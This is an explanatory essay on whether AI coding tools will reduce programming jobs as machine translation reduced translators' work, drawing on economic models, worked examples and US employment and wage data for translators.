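# Will AI coding follow translation and creative work? The labour-market evidence

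## What would it mean for coding to follow translation and creative work?

Translation, illustration and copywriting (writing advertising and marketing text) were among the first white-collar trades in which software began to do work that clients had paid people to do. The software was machine translation, which turns text in one language into text in another, and generative AI, which produces new text, images or computer code from instructions in ordinary language. The generative AI systems that produce text and code are called large language models, and ChatGPT is the best-known example. Programmers now use these models to write much of their code, so people in and around the software industry have begun to ask whether programming jobs will follow the same course as translators' jobs.

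People who think coding will follow translation and creative work usually mean that machines take over routine commercial work, leaving a smaller set of senior roles. Routine commercial work is paid work to a standard brief where "good enough" satisfies the client, such as a product manual, a stock illustration or a simple website. "The pattern" is short for this claim about machines and jobs.

In an interview with Rodgers (2026), *What Software Engineering Can Teach Us About AI And The Future*, the Oxford economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey expects some senior managerial roles in software to survive, but far fewer engineers than there are now, because he thinks coding tools mostly automate existing tasks and do not create new ones. The programmer canro91 (2025) compared coding with translation directly in the blog post *Now I See Why Translators Are Panicking Over AI*. After an AI assistant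 did most of a translation into Spanish, canro91 wrote that AI may already be turning translators into proofreaders and that coders could be next. Boris Cherny, who created the programming tool Claude Code, went further than either, saying in February that the job title of software engineer could be gone by the end of the year (Fortune, 2026). Cherny has an obvious interest in the tool's reputation, and the title is still in everyday use with the year almost over.

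By contrast, Anna Brailsford, who runs the coding-education company Code First Girls, told Rodgers that demand for software engineers will be higher than ever by 2030, but that it will be for people who can design and connect whole systems. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, also expect demand to hold steady or grow. They argue that AI speeds up the writing of code, but people still have to decide what to build and answer for the result.

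One can reject the analogy and still accept much of the prediction. Dash (2026) argues in *What do coders do after AI?* that AI takes the creative part of creative work and leaves the drudgery, whereas in coding it takes the drudgery. Dash still expects disaster for the larger group of coders who write standardised business code for a steady salary.

### When usable automation arrived

Frey's essay on machine translation begins with a 1954 experiment on an IBM 701 computer. A sceptical official report in 1966 led funders to cut back, and the first widely accessible online service, Babel Fish, arrived only in 1997. Google Translate followed in 2006. The later dates matter more for the labour market, because a tool has to be both good enough and easy to access before clients change what they order.

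| Year | What arrived | Whose work it could do |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Google Translate as a phone app | Translators |
| 2016 | Neural machine translation, which reads much more fluently | Translators |
| 2021 | GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types | Coders |
| 2022 | Image generators such as Midjourney; ChatGPT, on 30 November | Illustrators, copywriters, and again translators and coders |
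| 2025 | Coding agents such as Claude Code, which carry out whole programming tasks with little supervision | Coders |

"Coders" here means workers in occupations where programming is an important skill, including software developers and computer programmers.

Coding and translation are hard to compare directly because translators have competed with free, imperfect tools for more than fifteen years, and coders have competed with agents for less than two. In Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*, Marc Eybert-Guillon, whose firm adapts video games for foreign markets, was already joking in 2023 about newcomers to a threat that translators had been hearing about for a decade. In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a newsletter from June 2026, John Burn-Murdoch dates the slowdown in the growth of the number of American translators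 and interpreters to around 2010, while the marked fall in numbers came in the last five years. In 2012, employment figures would have shown little more than slower growth. So a healthy headcount of coders in 2026 doesn't show that coding will avoid translation's decline. But coders aren't necessarily just ten years behind translators, since coding tools have improved much faster than Google Translate did in its early years.

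### Five signs

"Following translation" is too vague to check as it stands. If the pattern holds in a field, five things should be visible there:

1. Clients commission less work from people.
2. Rates fall, whether per word, per image or per hour.
3. Workers spend their time checking machine output where they used to make the thing themselves.
4. A smaller senior group keeps its work and its pay.
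5. The route in for beginners closes.

These signs can occur separately, and much of the confusion in the public argument comes from treating one as proof of the others. In post-editing, for example, a translator corrects a machine's draft for less pay than translating from scratch would earn. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times that one big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing. This is evidence of the second and third signs but not the first, because the agency may be ordering as many minutes of subtitles as before, or more.

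The third sign can also appear without the second. O'Connor found experienced software developers writing little or no code by hand and spending more time on judgement and coordination, which she says makes the job more human in some ways. But coders interviewed for a research project described in *Will AI replace coders* (Vredenburgh and Wong, 2026) feared becoming "babysitters" who merely validate what the machine produces. Neither account mentions a pay cut.

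The fifth sign may be the most likely to appear alone. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), a study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found a link between AI and falling employment across occupations, but only for younger workers. In software, Seldo (2026), drawing on labour statistics in *We are all Product Engineers now*, reports that the market for junior programmers has been badly damaged while the market for senior ones is growing. If that is right, the fifth sign is present but the fourth is only partly so, because senior programmers are keeping their work but the group isn't shrinking. This might not last. Nick Myers, a technology director with thirty years' experience, pointed out to Rodgers that one has to be a junior before one can be a senior, so an occupation that stops admitting beginners will eventually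 run short of experts.

The fourth sign deserves particular suspicion because people who cite translation as a precedent tend to assume it. Many experienced translators told O'Connor that they refuse post-editing work and that less skilled people replace them as they leave. If their experience is typical, translation has tended to lose its senior workers rather than its routine ones, so the precedent gives coders no reason to think seniority will protect them.

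### Tasks, effects and exposure

Economists who study automation start by distinguishing a job from the tasks that make it up. A subtitler translates dialogue, fits it to the timing of the scene and settles doubtful points with the client, and a machine may do only the translation. Automation rarely eliminates whole jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, of which automation eliminated only one, the elevator operator. Others, such as the telegraph operator, disappeared because new technology made the service unnecessary.

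When a machine does tasks that clients used to pay workers for, demand for those workers falls. This is the displacement effect. For example, an agency that sends out raw machine translations doesn't need a translator. But a machine can also make workers' output cheaper or better, so that clients buy more of it and demand for the workers rises. This is the productivity effect. For example, a bakery that could never afford a custom website orders one once a developer using AI can build it at half the price.

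Both effects can operate on the same occupation at once, and an outside observer sees only the net effect. In *AI and Jobs*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) found that after the release of ChatGPT, translators' work and earnings fell on a freelance platform (a website where clients post jobs and freelancers bid for them), while web developers' work and earnings rose on the same platform. The direction depends partly on the price elasticity of demand (the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent). In Qiao and colleagues' model, the net effect can change from gain to loss once AI ability passes an inflection point.

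Many headlines about jobs at risk are based on a different measure, exposure, which is the share of an occupation's tasks that current AI can do or that people use it for. If AI can do six of a copywriter's ten tasks, the exposure is 60 per cent, but that doesn't show whether the copywriter will lose the job, earn less or take on twice as many clients. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the available measures and found only one consistent result, that better-paid occupations are more exposed. They found it unclear whether exposure helps or harms workers. The measures cover what is technically feasible but leave out the costs, laws and habits that determine how fast people adopt the technology. Vredenburgh and Wong make the same point with virtual reality headsets, which technology leaders once promoted as the future of office work but most offices still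 don't use.

### Measuring change against what would have happened

To say that AI reduced employment in an occupation, a researcher needs an estimate of what employment would have been without AI, called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so the estimated job loss depends on how the researcher constructs it. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States where adoption of Google Translate differed. From this comparison, Frey puts the shortfall between 2010 and 2023 at about 28,000 translator jobs. These are jobs that were never created, rather than translators who were dismissed.

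Difference-in-differences is a common way to build a counterfactual. It compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a group thought to be unaffected. Suppose that translators on a platform went from ten jobs a month to seven after ChatGPT appeared, while workers in a trade ChatGPT couldn't affect went from ten to nine, evidently because demand had fallen across the platform. Subtracting the second change from the first leaves a loss of two jobs a month to attribute to ChatGPT, rather than three. The method depends on the assumption that the two groups would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT. It also gives the wrong answer if ChatGPT does affect the comparison group, for instance because displaced translators move into that trade and compete for its jobs.

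### Three findings that are easy to confuse

Slower growth, fewer jobs and lower pay are separate findings, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, an occupation of 1,000 people that would have grown by 5 per cent a year without AI, but grows by only 2 per cent, has about 1,104 members after five years instead of 1,276. The same figures could support a report that AI has destroyed 172 jobs and a report that employment is at a record high.

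Something like this explains the contradictory reports about translators. Michigan Public (2024) reported that mass job losses among translators had not happened, but Frey estimates that the profession already had thousands fewer jobs than it would have had otherwise. The evidence on software is similar so far. Crane and Soto (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, found in *AI and Coder Employment* that growth in coder employment slowed sharply after ChatGPT's release, though employment kept growing. Narayanan and Kapoor read the paper as good news for coders, but translation's record since 2010 might support a less optimistic reading.

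Pay can move independently of both. If a translator's rate per word halves but she translates twice as many words an hour, she earns the same as before, so a fall in rates doesn't necessarily mean a fall in income. Average pay can also rise without anyone getting a raise. If a firm employs two juniors at $50,000 and two seniors at $100,000, its average salary is $75,000. If it lets the juniors go, the average rises to $100,000. Anyone looking for the fourth sign in average pay has to rule out this kind of change in staffing first.

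### The workers whom official statistics miss

An employee, such as an interpreter on a hospital's staff, has a continuing contract with one employer, while a freelancer, such as Čermoch with his subtitles, sells work job by job. Qiao and colleagues expected AI to affect freelancers first. An employer who needs less work done must dismiss someone or wait for someone to leave, but a freelancer's client can just stop sending files.

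Official statistics capture the first kind of loss much better than the second. Employer payroll surveys leave out the self-employed, and Burn-Murdoch notes that the American data on translators cover only employees. Household surveys can count the self-employed, but a freelancer who has lost half her clients still counts as working. National figures also exclude workers abroad. The platform that Qiao and colleagues studied has freelancers and clients in more than 180 countries, and American employment figures don't change when an American company stops hiring a translator in Prague.

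The gap can bias comparisons in either direction. Burn-Murdoch thinks it probably hides losses among translators, since freelancers lack the contracts and regulations that protect employees. Among coders, it may hide some gains. Crane and Soto's method can't capture self-employment, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that part of the slowdown Crane and Soto measured comes from programmers leaving to start their own businesses.

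## When does automating part of a job reduce demand for the people who do it?

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job." The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), pointed out that lawyers in this position might instead have less work, and the profession would then need fewer of them. The outcome depends largely on how much more work clients order once it is cheaper.

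Suppose AI halves the labour in each unit of output (a translated page, say, or a website) and the price halves too. If the price elasticity of demand is ε at every price, clients buy 2^ε times as much as before. Each unit takes half the labour, so total demand for labour changes by a factor of 2^ε ÷ 2, which is 2^(ε − 1). For an occupation that starts with 100 workers:

| Elasticity | Output compared with before | Workers needed |
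|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 71 |
| 1 | 2 times | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 141 |

An elasticity of 1 is the dividing line. Below it the displacement effect is larger, and above it the productivity effect is.

This calculation assumes that clients get the whole saving. They won't if labour is only part of the cost, or if an agency keeps some of the saving as profit. Suppose labour per unit halves but the price falls by only a quarter. At an elasticity of 1.5, demand for labour then falls by 23 per cent instead of rising by 41 per cent. The elasticity would have to be about 2.4 to keep demand for labour from falling.

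The calculation also assumes that every unit still needs a person. If machines handle half of the orders with nobody involved, the occupation with an elasticity of 1.5 needs 71 workers instead of 141, the same number as if the elasticity had been 0.5. Demand for the work can therefore grow rapidly while demand for workers falls. This is a particular risk in routine commercial work, where clients have the least reason to involve a person.

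The elasticity also need not stay the same as prices keep falling. A manufacturer that translates its manuals into five languages might order ten when the price halves, but its customers read a limited number of languages. Where demand does grow, the extra spending may go to other sectors. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that cheaper output in one sector can raise employment in another, which is good for the economy but does little for a translator. They add that most of the theory compares the labour market before and after the change and leaves out the unemployment and retraining in between.

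### The inflection point

In the elasticity arithmetic, AI affects workers only by making their output cheaper. Qiao and colleagues built a model to explain the opposite outcomes for translators and web developers, and in that model AI also takes away some of the workers' clients.

The model has n identical freelancers who all sell the same service. AI ability, a, is the share of a job's tasks that AI can complete, from 0 to 1. A job costs the freelancer c without AI and (1 − a)c with it. Most of this cost is the freelancer's time. The price of a job is S(a) − bQ, where Q is the total number of jobs the freelancers do and b is how much each extra job lowers the price. The market potential, S(a), falls as AI improves because more clients use AI themselves instead of hiring someone.

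Each worker chooses how many jobs to take on, q, knowing that extra jobs push the price down (economists call this Cournot competition). The worker's profit is q × [S(a) − bQ − (1 − a)c]. It is highest where S(a) − bQ − bq − (1 − a)c = 0. Since the workers are identical, Q = nq, and so

q = [S(a) − (1 − a)c] / [b(n + 1)]

As AI improves, the numerator of this fraction changes at the rate S′(a) + c, where c is the saving on each job and S′(a), which is negative, is the loss of market potential. Workers get more jobs as long as the saving is larger than the loss. The inflection point is the level of AI ability at which S′(a) + c = 0, and beyond it every further improvement reduces the number of jobs they get. Profit equals bq², so it rises and falls with the number of jobs.

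In one example, S(a) = 100 − 80a², c = 40, b = 1 and n = 9, so S′(a) = −160a and the inflection point is at a = 0.25. The last column of the table gives working time as a multiple of the time one job took before AI, treating the whole cost of a job as time.

| AI ability (a) | Jobs per worker | Price per job | Revenue per worker | Profit per worker | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 46 | 276 | 36 | 6.0 |
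| 0.25 | 6.5 | 36.5 | 237 | 42 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 26 | 156 | 36 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

By the model's measure, workers are best off at a = 0.25, even though their revenue has fallen from 276 to about 237 by that point. They have more jobs, but the price per job has dropped faster than the number of jobs has risen. They come out ahead only because each job takes less of their time. A freelancer who needs the income and can't sell the spare hours might not consider this a gain.

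Revenue could rise at first only if the elasticity of demand were above 1 at the starting price, the same threshold as before. Here the elasticity is 46/54, or about 0.85, so revenue doesn't rise at first. Qiao and colleagues prove that revenue falls after the inflection point, but their proposition doesn't cover revenue before it. They test the model on data from a platform, which records freelancers' earnings but not their profit. In the model, rising earnings mean that AI hasn't yet reached the inflection point, but earnings can fall either before or after it.

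In Qiao and colleagues' model, web developers are in a "honeymoon phase" that translators have permanently left. This is worrying for coders because it implies that their present gains don't predict how they will fare later. How seriously to take this implication depends on three features of the model.

Because the workers in the model are identical, they all gain or lose together, so the model can't predict that a senior group will survive. It can, however, produce a smaller group with plenty of work. If three of the nine workers in the example leave the trade when a = 0.5, the other six get about 8.6 jobs each, more than anyone had before AI. But the model doesn't determine who stays, so those six could just as easily be the cheapest workers as the most experienced.

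The single inflection point also follows from the assumption that S(a) falls slowly at first and then faster and faster. Qiao and colleagues defend this by arguing that adoption accelerates as clients recommend AI to each other, know-how spreads, and other businesses build specialised tools. That is plausible, but it is also plausible that the least demanding clients would leave as soon as a passable tool appears and the rest would stay. With S(a) = 100 − 80a + 40a² and everything else as before, jobs per worker fall from 6 to 5 at a = 0.5 and recover to 6 at a = 1. In such a market, the bad phase would come first. Even if the assumed shape is right, we cannot use the model to calculate where a real occupation's inflection point lies, as Qiao and colleagues acknowledge.

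Finally, S(a) can only fall. In the model, AI can attract buyers by lowering the price, but it can't create a kind of work that nobody ordered before. Historically, new kinds of work have mattered a great deal. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that new work offsets job losses from automation partly by creating new areas of expertise that pay a premium. It traces the emergence of new work to surges in demand in particular places and periods. So the model may work reasonably well for a market whose product stays the same, such as the translation of product manuals, but poorly for one that keeps inventing products.

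### Whether the easy or the hard tasks go

Neither calculation accounts for which tasks a machine takes over. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that this determines what happens to pay. In their theory, a job contains tasks of differing difficulty, and anyone who holds the job must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't do. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, workers spend their time on the hard ones, which fewer people can do, so pay rises and employment falls compared with other occupations. If a machine takes over the hard tasks, more people can do what remains, so pay falls and employment rises.

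Their main example compares two kinds of clerk whose work computers transformed after 1980. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, who kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks were left with counting, stocking and weighing after computers took over tasks such as checking prices against a threshold.

| Occupation | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Real hourly pay in 1980 | Real hourly pay in 2018 |
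|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

An exposure measure would have treated these two occupations much alike.

To test the idea on 303 American occupations, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of each occupation's tasks from 1977 and 2018, using a language model to match tasks by meaning and find which had disappeared and which were new. They then scored each task's expertise by its vocabulary, on the theory that people use rare, specialised words mostly when a subject requires them. By this measure, dispatchers' work came to require less expertise because tasks such as rerouting telegraph and submarine cable circuits disappeared. Proofreaders' work came to require more because it lost tasks such as placing the proof and the copy side by side on a reading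 board. The method has odd failures, such as giving a low score to devising procedures for physical testing of materials, which is physicists' work. But occupations that score higher generally pay more, even among workers with similar education.

The study measured expertise in standard deviations, based on how widely occupations differed in 1980. Occupations where expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation had about 1.8 per cent higher pay and about 5 per cent lower employment than others. Separately, occupations whose list of tasks grew by 10 per cent had about 14 per cent more employment. So when a machine takes the easy tasks, both effects reduce employment, because fewer tasks remain and they require more expertise on average. When it takes the hard tasks, the loss of tasks reduces employment, but the occupation becomes easier to enter, which increases it.

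The evidence for pay is stronger than the evidence for employment. Autor and Thompson also estimated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. The estimated change predicted later changes in pay well, but it predicted changes in employment only when they excluded four occupations that had collapsed, including telephone operators. Their model can't account for a collapse because it assumes that every occupation keeps some work that machines can't do. But anyone studying the future of translators or coders would want to include those cases.

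There are two other reasons for caution. The model assumes an elasticity of demand above 1, but Autor and Thompson concede that employment of accounting clerks may have fallen because businesses needed only so much bookkeeping. They also couldn't confidently tell whether average pay in an occupation rose because the same people earned more or because different people were doing the work.

Losing easy tasks looks much more like the pattern of a smaller, better-paid group behind a higher barrier to entry. Losing hard tasks leads to roughly the reverse, with seniors losing the premium on their skill and beginners getting in more easily. Coders who worry about becoming "babysitters" of machine output fear this second outcome.

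Either case could apply to coding, because the same task can be easy in one job and hard in another. Writing a standard function is easy for an engineer who designs whole systems, but it may be the hardest part of the job for a junior hired to write such functions. A tool that writes them could therefore make the senior's remaining work more expert and the junior's less so. The effect on translators similarly depends on how much knowledge it takes to correct a machine's draft. If it takes as much as translating, the machine has removed only the easier work, but if any fluent reader can do it, the machine has removed the work that required expertise.

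### Jobs as bundles

Autor and Thompson assume that each worker does all the tasks left in their job after automation, but a firm can also split the job up. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (2026) that exposure measures miss this. Employers pay for jobs, not separate tasks, so the effect of AI depends on how much it costs to separate the tasks AI can do from the rest.

A subtitler's job is a strong bundle if she has to work through the dialogue herself before she can settle doubtful points with the client. AI may make her faster, but the agency still needs her. If the agency can run the dialogue through a machine and pay someone else to fix the timing, the job is a weak bundle, and she may lose the translation work entirely. Legal responsibility can also keep tasks bundled when one person has to answer for the whole result. *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*,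 from the economics newsletter Noahpinion, uses the theory to explain why some specialists will keep their jobs largely as they are.

Seniority alone does not protect a worker in this account. A senior translator whose day consists of separable files is in a weak bundle, while a junior who handles one small client from start to finish may be in a strong one. Still, juniors are probably more exposed on average, since their work often consists of tasks that a senior has already separated out and handed over. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) presents a model in which the bundle can protect the top job while the less expert role that used to do the automated task disappears. Pay in the model depends on the most expert task left in a job, so a senior who keeps the hardest task keeps the pay that goes with it. Of these theories, Gans's comes closest to matching the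 pattern.

Firms can also combine the surviving tasks into new jobs. Gans gives the example of a radiologist whose hospital buys AI that reads scans. The hospital might create one broad role that covers both advising other doctors and supervising the AI, or it might split those duties between a senior clinician and a technical specialist. In either case, a study that counts radiologists under the old definition could miss much of the change. The same could happen in software if programmers take over product decisions and statisticians start to classify them under another occupation.

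A related theory explains why the last human task in a job might become more valuable. In Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, one bad component can ruin the whole product. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time between tasks. The quality of each task is multiplied by the quality of the others, so poor work on one reduces the value of all the rest.

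Suppose a worker splits eight hours between two tasks, the quality of each equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the output is the two qualities multiplied together. Four hours on each gives a value of 4 × 4 = 16. If a machine does one task at quality 4, the worker can spend all eight hours on the other, and the value rises to 4 × 8 = 32. Even a machine of quality 3 would raise it to 3 × 8 = 24. Partial automation also makes the worker harder to replace, because a machine would now need a quality of 8 to take over the second task without any loss, twice what was enough to match the worker on the first.

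This is a more hopeful account of Amodei's last 10 per cent, but it applies only where extra attention improves the result and the client will pay for the improvement. A client who is happy with a product worth 16 can now get it from the machine alone (4 × 4). Gans warns that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible threat, because the firm then has an alternative to the worker. In this theory, the worker who gains is the one who does the task on which quality depends. In software that is more likely to be the person who decides how a system fits together than the person who writes its routine parts, although a junior who does the critical task would gain.

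Two people with the same job title can also fare very differently. In Freund and Mann's model, from *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, when a machine takes over one task, the remaining tasks become more important, so the effect on a worker's wage depends on all of that worker's skills. A fast programmer who is bad at talking to clients may lose, while a slow one who is good at it may gain. Years of experience don't predict this well if the worker spent them getting better at the task the machine now does.

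### When the best workers take most of the market

A senior group might also survive because technology lets the best people serve more clients. Sherwin Rosen set out the theory in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). It applies when buyers don't see several mediocre performances as a substitute for one excellent one, and when a seller can reach many more buyers with little extra effort. Small differences in talent then lead to huge differences in income. Recorded music meets both conditions, so a slightly better singer can sell far more records than a slightly worse one.

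AI could bring the second condition to trades that never had it. If 100 translators each have ten clients, and AI lets each of them handle 100, the ten best could serve the whole market. The other 90, many of whom might have decades of experience, would lose their work unless demand grew. Rosen's theory predicts a small group at the top who get there through talent and reputation, not seniority. A brilliant beginner could in principle join them, though it is hard to build a reputation without any clients.

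The first condition is more doubtful. It almost never holds in routine commercial work, because a client who wants a usable product manual won't pay extra for the best translator. It is more likely to hold for a novel, or for software on which a company's revenue depends. AI can also bring weaker workers up to a decent standard, which reduces the differences in quality that superstars profit from.

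That levelling may not last. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, model workers who can either do a task themselves or delegate it to a machine. In many of the cases they study, inequality falls and then rises as the technology improves. This could happen if a mediocre machine helps only the weaker workers, while a better one also frees the strongest to concentrate on the tasks where their lead is greatest. The many experiments in which AI helps novices catch up with experts might therefore cover only the early period, when inequality is falling.

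## What happened to translators' jobs and pay?

In 2023, people who wanted to calm fears about ChatGPT often pointed to translators, who had worked alongside free machine translation for years. *Not lost in translation*, a working paper from the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), tracked online job advertisements for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. Lightcast, which supplied the data, announced in *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) that translation apps hadn't cut the number of advertisements. Michigan Public's *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs* (2024) still treated the survival of translators' jobs as a puzzle.

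That was a fair reading at the time, but it is now out of date. The OECD series stopped in 2019, which turned out to be the peak year for employed translators in the United States. It also started five years after Google Translate became a phone app, so it had no data from before the app for comparison. Clients rarely advertise freelance work as a vacancy, so the series would have missed most changes in it. Cuts of this less visible kind prompted Michigan Public's story. The language app Duolingo dropped about 10 per cent of its contractors, including translators, according to Tech.co's *AI Will Replace Humans in This Industry ‘in Three Years’ Claims CEO*.

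### The American job count

The longest series comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which surveys employers about their staff's occupations. It counted 18,600 interpreters and translators in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and about two and a half times as many in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*. The table adds a figure from the 2007 edition and later figures from WageDex's *Interpreters and Translators Salary*, which compiles the bureau's data.

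| Year | Employees | Average change per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 18,600 | |
| 2007 | 33,680 | +13% |
| 2011 | 47,950 | +9% |
| 2019 | 58,870 | +3% |
| 2021 | 52,170 | −6% |
| 2025 | 52,060 | 0% |

Growth clearly slowed after 2010. The later fall is harder to interpret, because nearly all of it happened between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Since then the number has stayed between about 51,500 and 53,500. In the Financial Times, Burn-Murdoch links the recent fall to newer AI translation tools, but the timing in this series doesn't fit well with large language models as the cause. Neural machine translation, which arrived in 2016, and the pandemic, which closed many of the schools, courts and conferences where interpreters work, may both have contributed.

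Burn-Murdoch also puts translators' share of American employment almost 20 per cent below its peak. The totals in *May 2019 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* and WageDex's *Average Salary in the U.S* give a slightly smaller fall of 16.5 per cent, from 401 translators per million jobs to 335. The number of translators fell by 12 per cent, and the rest of the decline in share comes from job growth in other occupations.

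The number of employees has been flat since 2021, but self-employment appears to have fallen after ChatGPT's release. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes a broader estimate that includes the self-employed. For 2023, this estimate was 78,300 jobs, of which 32 per cent were self-employed, as the trade news site Slator reported. For 2025, the bureau's *Interpreters and Translators* gives 73,900 jobs, of which 28 per cent were self-employed. Self-employment therefore fell from roughly 25,000 to 21,000, which accounts for essentially the whole decline. This fits Qiao and colleagues' expectation that AI would affect freelancers first, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the percentages are rounded and come from only two years.

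By contrast, Data USA's *Interpreters and translators* shows almost no change in the workforce, from 81,854 in 2018 to 82,682 in 2024. But its margins of error for men and women combine to about 7,000 people either way in 2024, so a loss of several thousand self-employed translators could easily fall within that margin.

The bureau now forecasts much slower growth than it did in 2016. That year it counted 68,200 jobs and expected 80,300 by 2026, according to Slator. By 2025 the occupation had gained fewer than half of the 12,100 extra jobs forecast. The bureau now expects 75,400 jobs by 2035, a rise of 2 per cent in ten years.

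### Interpreters in the same count

All of these figures combine translators, who work with written language, and interpreters, who work with speech or sign language. Machine translation reached written work first, so the combined count could hide a steeper fall among translators. For example, if half of the employees in 2019 were interpreters and their number has since grown by 5 per cent, the number of translators would have had to fall by nearly 30 per cent to produce the overall drop of 12 per cent.

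The Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't publish separate counts of interpreters and translators, and employers' industries are only a rough guide to the split. In May 2023, it counted 51,560 employees in the two jobs combined, including 10,270 in schools and 4,520 in general hospitals, where most of the language work is probably spoken or signed. The largest group, 18,150 people, worked in a category of professional services that includes both translation agencies and companies that supply interpreters.

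Applying the bureau's percentages to its totals suggests that education lost about 3,000 interpreter and translator jobs between 2023 and 2025, while professional services gained almost 2,000. These changes don't fit a simple pattern of interpreters prospering and translators disappearing. However, the bureau expects demand for American Sign Language interpreters to grow as deaf people make more use of video relay services, which let them hold phone conversations through an interpreter. A stable total in future might therefore be a poor guide to what is happening in written translation.

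### Pay

The typical translator with a staff job still earns more than most workers. Employed interpreters and translators earned a median wage (the wage that half of workers earn more than) of $60,170 in May 2025, against $50,980 for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Burn-Murdoch reports that typical translators' wages are now consistently below the average for the whole economy, but this is true only of the mean, which was $66,360 for interpreters and translators and $69,770 for all workers. The median is the better guide to an ordinary worker's position because a small number of very high salaries pull up the mean for the whole economy.

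But translators' pay advantage is shrinking. Their median pay was about 25 per cent above the national median in 2016, 30 per cent above in 2019 and 18 per cent above in 2025, though a change in how the bureau classifies occupations makes the 2016 and 2019 figures less comparable. WageDex calculates that translators' median pay rose by 16.1 per cent from 2019 to 2025, while the typical occupation's rose by 24.5 per cent. American consumer prices rose by about a quarter over the same period, so the median translator's pay bought less in 2025 than in 2019.

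Pay rose more slowly for the best-paid translators than for the lowest-paid. In May 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a tenth of employed interpreters and translators earned less than $29,740 and a tenth earned more than $96,480. By 2025, the lower threshold had risen 25 per cent to $37,070, and the upper one only 7 per cent to $103,660. If senior translators had kept their pay while machines took the routine work, one would expect the top to pull away. Low wages rose quickly across the American economy in these years, so the gains at the bottom may have nothing to do with translation, but that doesn't explain why pay at the top fell so far behind inflation.

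These figures also miss a common cause of lost income, a cut in hours. The bureau calculates annual pay by multiplying the hourly wage by 2,080 hours, as if everyone worked full-time all year. A translator whose employer cuts her from 40 hours a week to 20 would appear with the same annual wage. Part-time work is common in the occupation, and the wage data leave out the self-employed. Data USA's estimate of average pay in 2024 is much lower, at $47,046, a third below its figure for the national average. Part-time work probably explains much of the gap between the two estimates, so the lower one doesn't prove that hourly rates collapsed.

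### Comparing places that used Google Translate more and less

None of this shows how much of the slowdown machine translation caused. Growth would have slowed even without Google Translate, because no occupation grows by 9 per cent a year forever. Measuring lost jobs against the 2007 to 2011 trend would therefore overstate the effect of machine translation. That trend would give about 138,000 employees in 2023, some 87,000 more than there were.

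Llanos-Paredes and Frey's comparison of local labour markets avoids this problem. They compared translators' employment in each market with local interest in Google Translate, measured from search data, and found that employment after 2010 grew less where interest rose more. Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), an automatically generated set of lecture notes on the study, puts the effect at 0.7 percentage points less growth in translator employment for each 1 per cent increase in use. With the 28,000 missing jobs in Frey's account, the occupation would have been more than a third larger in 2023.

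A simple comparison of this kind can understate or overstate the damage to translators. A city with many new immigrants may have both more Google Translate users and more work for interpreters, which would hide some of the damage. Or people may turn to Google Translate because their city already has few translators, which would make the damage look larger than it is.

To deal with this, Llanos-Paredes and Frey also used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how much people use Google Translate but affects translators' jobs only through that use. In a made-up example, some cities got fast mobile internet early because their terrain made it cheap to build. A few years later, use of Google Translate is 10 points higher in those cities, and translator employment has grown by 5 points less. If fast internet affected translators only through Google Translate, each extra point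 of use reduced employment growth by 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5 points. Immigration would distort this estimate only if it also varied with the terrain.

The calculation depends on the assumption that the instrument affects translators only through their clients' use of machine translation. In the example, fast internet might also let hospitals hire interpreters in other cities by video. Local interpreters would then lose work even if nobody used Google Translate, and the calculation would wrongly attribute their losses to machine translation. No statistical test can fully rule out such effects, so researchers have to argue against them from what they know about the instrument. If the instrument barely changes the use of machine translation, the calculation also divides by a number close to zero, so small chance variations in the data produce huge estimates.

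Llanos-Paredes and Frey report that their instrument and several placebo tests support the simple comparison. A placebo test looks for an effect where there shouldn't be one. For example, if Google Translate also appeared to reduce the number of plumbers, something other than translation would have to explain the result. The study also covered wages, but its headline findings concern employment and language skills, so it doesn't help much to explain what happened to pay.

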